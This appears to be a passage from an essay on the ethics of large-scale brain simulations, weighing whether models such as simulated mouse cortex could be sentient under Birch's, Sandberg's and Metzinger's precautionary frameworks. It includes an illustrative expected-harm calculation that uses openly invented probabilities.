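The claim that the models are crude copies is well supported, but concluding that they can't feel requires assuming that only a close copy of a brain could. That assumption is doubtful, because octopuses and insects have nervous systems very unlike ours and Birch counts both as sentience candidates. A very poor copy of a mouse brain could still have whatever matters for feeling, while an excellent copy of a few cubic millimetres of cortex could have none of it.

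Modellers also don't always describe their work as crude. In 2008 Markram called his column the only brain model that was "totally biologically accurate", and his project manager, Felix Schürmann, told Lehrer that the simulation was getting to the point of giving better results than an actual experiment. A modeller can consistently trust a model's electrical responses and deny that it feels anything, but needs a specific reason for the denial, such as the lack of neuromodulators or of any learned distinction between good and bad. "Too crude" is not specific enough, because it implies that some level of detail would be sufficient without indicating which.

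The reply is strongest for networks that nobody meant as models of a brain. Farisco and colleagues cite a five-part classification of large simulations by how faithful they are to biology. It ranges from models that could replace a part of the brain and connect to the rest, to demonstrations of what a computer can handle, with no claim to match the data. The Jülich group's random test network is one of these demonstrations. Its builders' modesty about it fits the evidence, because the network has neither the anatomy nor the functions that might support feeling.

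### Consciousness in recent research, and what reviewers check

Recent papers discuss consciousness mainly as something for models to explain. *The coming decade of digital brain research*, a 2024 paper on the future of the field, lists it with sleep, vision and language among the subjects on which the Human Brain Project produced new insights. The 2025 macaque model of ignition was also built to explain consciousness. The papers on the largest networks, such as those for JUPITER and CerebroSim, are mostly about memory, speed and scale.

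Simulated seizures are the closest thing to a welfare issue in this literature, and researchers have discussed them as a question of accuracy. When a reviewer suggested that the bursts in the new Blue Brain model looked epileptic, the argument that followed concerned firing rates. The Allen Institute likewise presents seizures in the mouse-cortex model as a research topic, alongside how brain waves affect focus. Treating seizures this way is understandable if the models have no experiences.

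Ethical review does cover the sources of these projects' data. Walker told Greguric that the Human Brain Project's ethics committee checked compliance with the laws on animal experiments, research on people, privacy and informed consent. Where a country had its own rules, the project left decisions to local committees, and for data from China it tried to ensure that the research met European standards. These checks protect the animals and people who supply the measurements, but none of the laws he listed covers what researchers do to the model afterwards.

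## Does precaution ask anything of present projects?

Nobody can prove that a simulated cortex feels nothing, and several philosophers have proposed rules for acting under this kind of uncertainty. These rules apply under different conditions, so one may cover a model that another does not.

### Treating a copy like the original

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the Oxford roadmap on brain emulation, used to simulate neural networks. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recalls switching off his office computer one evening and realising that he was deleting a network. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he stepped on as he crossed the floor, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

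Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his rule to presume that an emulation may share the mental properties of the brain it copies, and to treat it "correspondingly". Under this rule, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Evidence can overturn the presumption, and Sandberg gave two examples in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. If the emulation's electrical activity looked unlike the real animal's, the copy would be a poor one. If it showed the counterpart of an epileptic seizure, it would probably not be conscious, though he found this case closer to something worrying.

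The rule covers emulations, which Sandberg's *Can software suffer* (2014) defines as software made by scanning "a particular brain" and reproducing essentially the same internal causal structure. The mouse-cortex model meets neither condition. The Digital Brain meets the first, since its builders scanned one man, and if the rule applied they would need to treat the model as they would treat him. But its wiring is random below the level of the voxel, so it does not have his brain's causal structure.

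*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines an emulation more loosely, as a model that "aims to match" a brain's components and causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Under this definition, the mouse model could fall under Sandberg's rule because of what its builders aim to do. Even then, the original to compare it with is a mouse's cortex without the rest of the mouse. For the Blue Brain model, the original is a piece of tissue, and researchers don't anaesthetise brain slices before stimulating them.

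The rule also doesn't cover systems that copy no animal. Spaun can recognise digits and learn from reward, but its builders designed its connections instead of copying them from an animal, so Sandberg's analogy doesn't apply to it. Sandberg told Ars Technica that no simulation worried him at the time, though he expected that to change within a few years.

### Candidates, and rules that run ahead

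Birch holds that people have a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, which he defines as suffering that comes from an indefensible activity or from failing to take proportionate precautions. He thinks it is reckless or negligent to put a sentience candidate at risk without considering precautions. He applies this whether or not a system copies anything.

His requirement that people know enough to design precautions is particularly hard to meet for cortical simulations. If the mouse-cortex team wanted to be kind to its model, it could raise the input current, lower it or stop the run, but nobody knows which of these would make the model feel better.

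Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, is sceptical about present organoids because they lack a functioning brainstem, and scientists agree that a brain-dead person is not sentient. But he sees early warning signs in organoid research. Most of the large simulations also lack a brainstem, and CerebroSim's brainstem consists of the same generic circuits as the rest of its network.

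The lower category, investigation priority, is easier to reach. Birch includes large language models in it but not plants. Biologists already understand the inner workings of plants fairly well and don't expect them to change quickly, whereas a language model may have learned unknown algorithms in training. Cortical simulations have something in common with both. Like plants, they are fairly well understood, since their builders wrote the equations and set the wiring. Most of them never learn, so they have had little chance to acquire hidden abilities. But the next model may be very different from the last, so there is more reason to monitor the line of research than to investigate any single network.

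Birch's "run-ahead principle" is meant for this situation. He wants regulation to stay ahead of what present technology would justify, taking account of where it could credibly go. He proposes licences for companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so. Licence holders would follow a code of practice. He suggests that it might require them to:

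- explain how the benefits of the work balance its risks;
- submit that explanation to an independent panel;
- publish at once any behaviour that counts as a marker of sentience in animals;
- disclose how many possible candidates they are creating, and of what kind.

How far ahead to look depends on how fast the field is moving. Birch describes OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011 with the aim of emulating the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* and has still not succeeded. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reports that experts expect an emulation of even a few seconds of human brain activity in the mid-2040s at the earliest, unless advanced AI speeds up the work. Emulating a mouse brain should be easier. This leaves time to prepare, and much of the code would require little extra work from existing projects. The Blue Brain Project has already published its models. The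 CerebroSim team would have to report how many seconds of brain activity it simulated, which its paper omits.

Lakhany objects that Birch's framework cannot both guide action and stay neutral between theories. Birch accepts as reasonable the view that all living things are conscious, yet his criteria exclude plants. Simulations raise the same problem, because the framework also leaves out the view that every network with loops feels something. This is a fair criticism of the claim to neutrality, but the framework can still guide policy. A rule that protected whatever any theory counts as conscious would protect everything, so it would not help anyone decide what to do.

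### A ban until 2050

Thomas Metzinger would go further. In *Artificial suffering* (2021), he calls for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He wants researchers to refine its terms as evidence accumulates. His argument starts from what *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) calls the Principle of Pathocentrism, which ties moral concern to sentience. He fears an "explosion" of suffering if people create huge numbers of suffering minds, perhaps without noticing. Birch compares the danger to the fast-growing chicken breeds of the 1950s, which governments could have prevented far more easily than they can undo now.

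Metzinger had already made a related argument in 2003, in a passage that Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes. He wrote that no ethics committee would let scientists engineer infants with mental deficits in order to study them, but that the first conscious machines could be just like such infants, with nobody to represent them on the committee. Existing simulations certainly have deficits, since they lack most of a brain. But the comparison holds only if somebody in the model experiences those deficits, and there is no evidence that anybody does.

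Whether the ban would cover present projects depends largely on what their builders intend and believe. The Blue Brain Project denied that it aimed to simulate consciousness, but Markram's hope of finding out how much detail a model needs before it "takes off" comes much closer to a direct aim. As worded, the ban would restrain researchers who worry that their networks might feel something. A modeller who is sure that they feel nothing would escape it, because the ban covers only risks taken knowingly. Birch points out that such confidence doesn't rule out recklessness, since a drunk driver who believes he is driving safely is still reckless.

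Birch considers a ban based on the type of research. It could cover any neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal that is a sentience candidate, and any attempt to build a minimal version of what a theory of consciousness requires. He admits that the ban's scope would be odd. It might well include the 960-neuron ignition network of 2005, but it would not include CerebroSim, which has 86 billion neurons and random wiring.

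Others reject the ban altogether. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that it rests on a category error and is unsound as formulated. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, thinks outlawing emulations would forfeit their benefits and could push the work towards unscrupulous people. Birch accepts that a moratorium is probably the safest option but doubts it is necessary if a milder measure would reduce the risk enough. His doubt seems justified for present simulations, because a disclosure rule would reveal worrying changes in a model while restricting research far less.

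### When is a chance too small to count?

All three positions allow a very small chance that a simulation suffers. One response is to set a probability threshold below which no duty arises. Birch rejects "we can't rule out sentience" as a test because it would exclude nothing, which is also a reason to have a threshold.

Estimates of very small probabilities are also mostly guesswork. No evidence distinguishes a chance of one in a million from one in a billion, yet choosing between them changes any calculation a thousandfold. Where people can't tell a pleasant state from an unpleasant one, a tiny chance of sentience gives them no reason to choose one action over another.

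The usual objection is that small chances add up. In an interview with the philosopher Jeff Sebo for 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez worries about a future with thousands or millions of AI systems, each with a small chance of being sentient. A brain simulation can also run many times. The Blue Brain team's first calibration alone took fifty short simulations. Builders also run versions that they later throw away, and Carboncopies, an organisation that works towards emulation, lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical issues.

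Running the same model more times increases how much suffering there would be if it can suffer, but doesn't make it more likely that there is any. If the model's organisation cannot produce feeling, no run will, and if it can, probably every run will. Repeated car journeys are different because each adds its own small chance of a crash. The number of runs therefore matters if the threshold for precaution depends on the expected amount of suffering, but not if it depends only on the probability of suffering.

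Runs that use different networks are a harder case. The program for the macaque model generates new random connections whenever it is given a new random seed. If feeling depended on a rare pattern of wiring, each new network would be another chance of producing it, and the threshold should apply to all the networks together. But random wiring is so unlikely to reproduce the organisation of an animal's brain that even millions of networks would make little difference.

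### An example with invented numbers

A calculation shows which of these uncertainties matter most. The probabilities below are invented, and only the computing speed comes from a real project. The expected amount of unpleasant experience is:

expected unpleasant seconds = P(digital) × P(network) × P(unpleasant) × simulated seconds

The chance that the mouse-cortex model suffers can be estimated by multiplying three probabilities. P(digital) is the chance that a program on an ordinary computer can have experiences. P(network) is the chance that this network has the right organisation for experience, if programs can have experiences. P(unpleasant) is the chance that its experience is unpleasant, if it has any. If these are set at 0.2, 1 in 10,000 and 0.1, the chance that the model suffers is 1 in 500,000.

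Now suppose that Fugaku did nothing else for a year. At 32 seconds of computing per simulated second, it would produce about 985,000 seconds of activity, or just over eleven days. The expected amount of unpleasant experience is then:

0.2 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 985,000 ≈ 2 seconds

These two seconds are an average over possibilities. On these figures, there is a 1 in 500,000 chance that all eleven days are unpleasant, and otherwise there is no suffering. The calculation ignores how intense the suffering would be. The next table changes one factor at a time.

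| Change | Expected unpleasant seconds per year of computing |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| P(digital) falls tenfold, to 0.02 | 0.2 |
| P(digital) rises to certainty | 10 |
| P(unpleasant) rises tenfold, to certainty | 20 |
| P(network) rises tenfold, to 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| P(network) rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 100 | 200 |
| P(network) falls a thousandfold, to 1 in 10 million | 0.002 |
| Ten times as many simulated seconds | 20 |

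A tenfold change in any factor changes the answer tenfold, but some factors can reasonably vary much more than others. P(digital) can rise only fivefold from 0.2 and P(unpleasant) only tenfold from 0.1, but informed people could put P(network) anywhere from one in a hundred to far below one in a million. P(network) therefore affects the result most, and it is the factor that depends on what a model contains. The dispute about functionalism matters less here, unless somebody is almost certain that functionalism is false.

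On the starting figures, Fugaku would have to run for about 1,800 years to match one hour of pain in a real mouse. With P(network) at 1 in 100, it would take about 18 years.

A model that is less likely to have welfare can still have a higher expected total if it runs fast enough. The fastest machine for the cortical microcircuit runs at 22.7 times the speed of real tissue, or about 716 million simulated seconds a year. Even if P(network) for this much simpler model were 1 in a million, a hundred times lower than for the mouse cortex, its expected total would be about 14 seconds, seven times the mouse cortex's. Anyone who relies on expected harm should therefore watch simple models that run continuously as well as impressive ones that run for a minute. With a probability threshold of, say, 1 in 1,000, neither model would count. The mouse cortex would reach that threshold only if P(network)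 rose to 5%.

### The costs of acting and of not acting

Restrictions on simulations could harm real animals. Birch suggests that emulated animals might eventually replace living ones in some experiments, and researchers can already do things to a model that they cannot do to a rat, such as cutting only the connections between two layers of cortex. But a model spares animals only if other scientists use it in place of an experiment, and Sandberg noted in a talk reported by Gizmodo that accurate simulations will probably require experiments on lab animals first, as the Blue Brain models did. Still, if a year of the mouse simulation spared even one mouse an hour of pain, that would be a very good exchange on the figures above.

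False alarms can do harm too. Birch warns that mistaken campaigns for AI systems could draw attention away from animals that can suffer, and Seth worries that people who credit machines with minds too easily will undervalue their own. Neuroscientists who hear that a network driven by random noise might be in agony may stop listening, and would then be harder to persuade when a later warning has better evidence.

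However, dismissing simulations risks becoming a habit. Birch expects people to dismiss a virtual mouse casually because it will never pass a language-based test. A laboratory that has run simulated seizures for twenty years without review will not easily start asking about welfare when its models improve.

Applying existing animal protection rules to simulations might not help much. Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most, so extending it could leave out models of both. He also finds little solid evidence that ethics review boards protect research subjects effectively. He suggests letting people sue on behalf of abused animal emulations, which would give outsiders a reason to monitor how the emulations are treated. Such a lawsuit would fail for present models because nobody could say what counts as abusing them.

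### Marks to watch for

Under Sandberg's rule, the important change would be a model that is wired from a map of one animal's synapses and reproduces activity recorded from that animal, including recordings not used to fit the model. A copy of the cubic millimetre that the MICrONS project mapped would still represent only a piece of tissue. The rule would begin to matter if such a copy extended to the thalamus and brainstem and controlled a virtual body.

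Birch's position gives more weight to what a model does. He imagines simulated insects that evolve in a virtual world, and he would take it seriously if they tended wounds, avoided places where they had been injured, and weighed harm against reward. These signs would be most convincing if nobody had programmed them in, because a designer can easily build a system to show whatever markers people look for. Hansen and Olesen, in *Self-maintenance and the evidence for artificial sentience*, add that such markers may be less reliable in a system that, unlike living things, does not maintain itself.

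Birch's proposed rule for organoids suggests another mark. He would treat an organoid as a sentience candidate if it had a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulated arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles. Some whole-brain models already switch between sleep-like and wake-like activity, but only when researchers change a setting. By analogy, a simulation would have this mark if a brainstem-like part made the switch itself, in response to the state of the rest of the model.

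A project could violate Metzinger's moratorium without changing its model if its team made consciousness its goal, or continued after finding evidence that the network might be conscious.

Those who calculate expected harm would watch for features that greatly raise P(network). Lasting plasticity would do so, especially if the network also learned to avoid threat signals. So would connecting existing models of pain pathways to a model of the rest of the brain. In that case, Sandberg suggests giving the model virtual painkillers or leaving out its pain systems. Present cortical models already leave these systems out, though not for welfare reasons, but a team simulating pain to test painkillers would have to include them.
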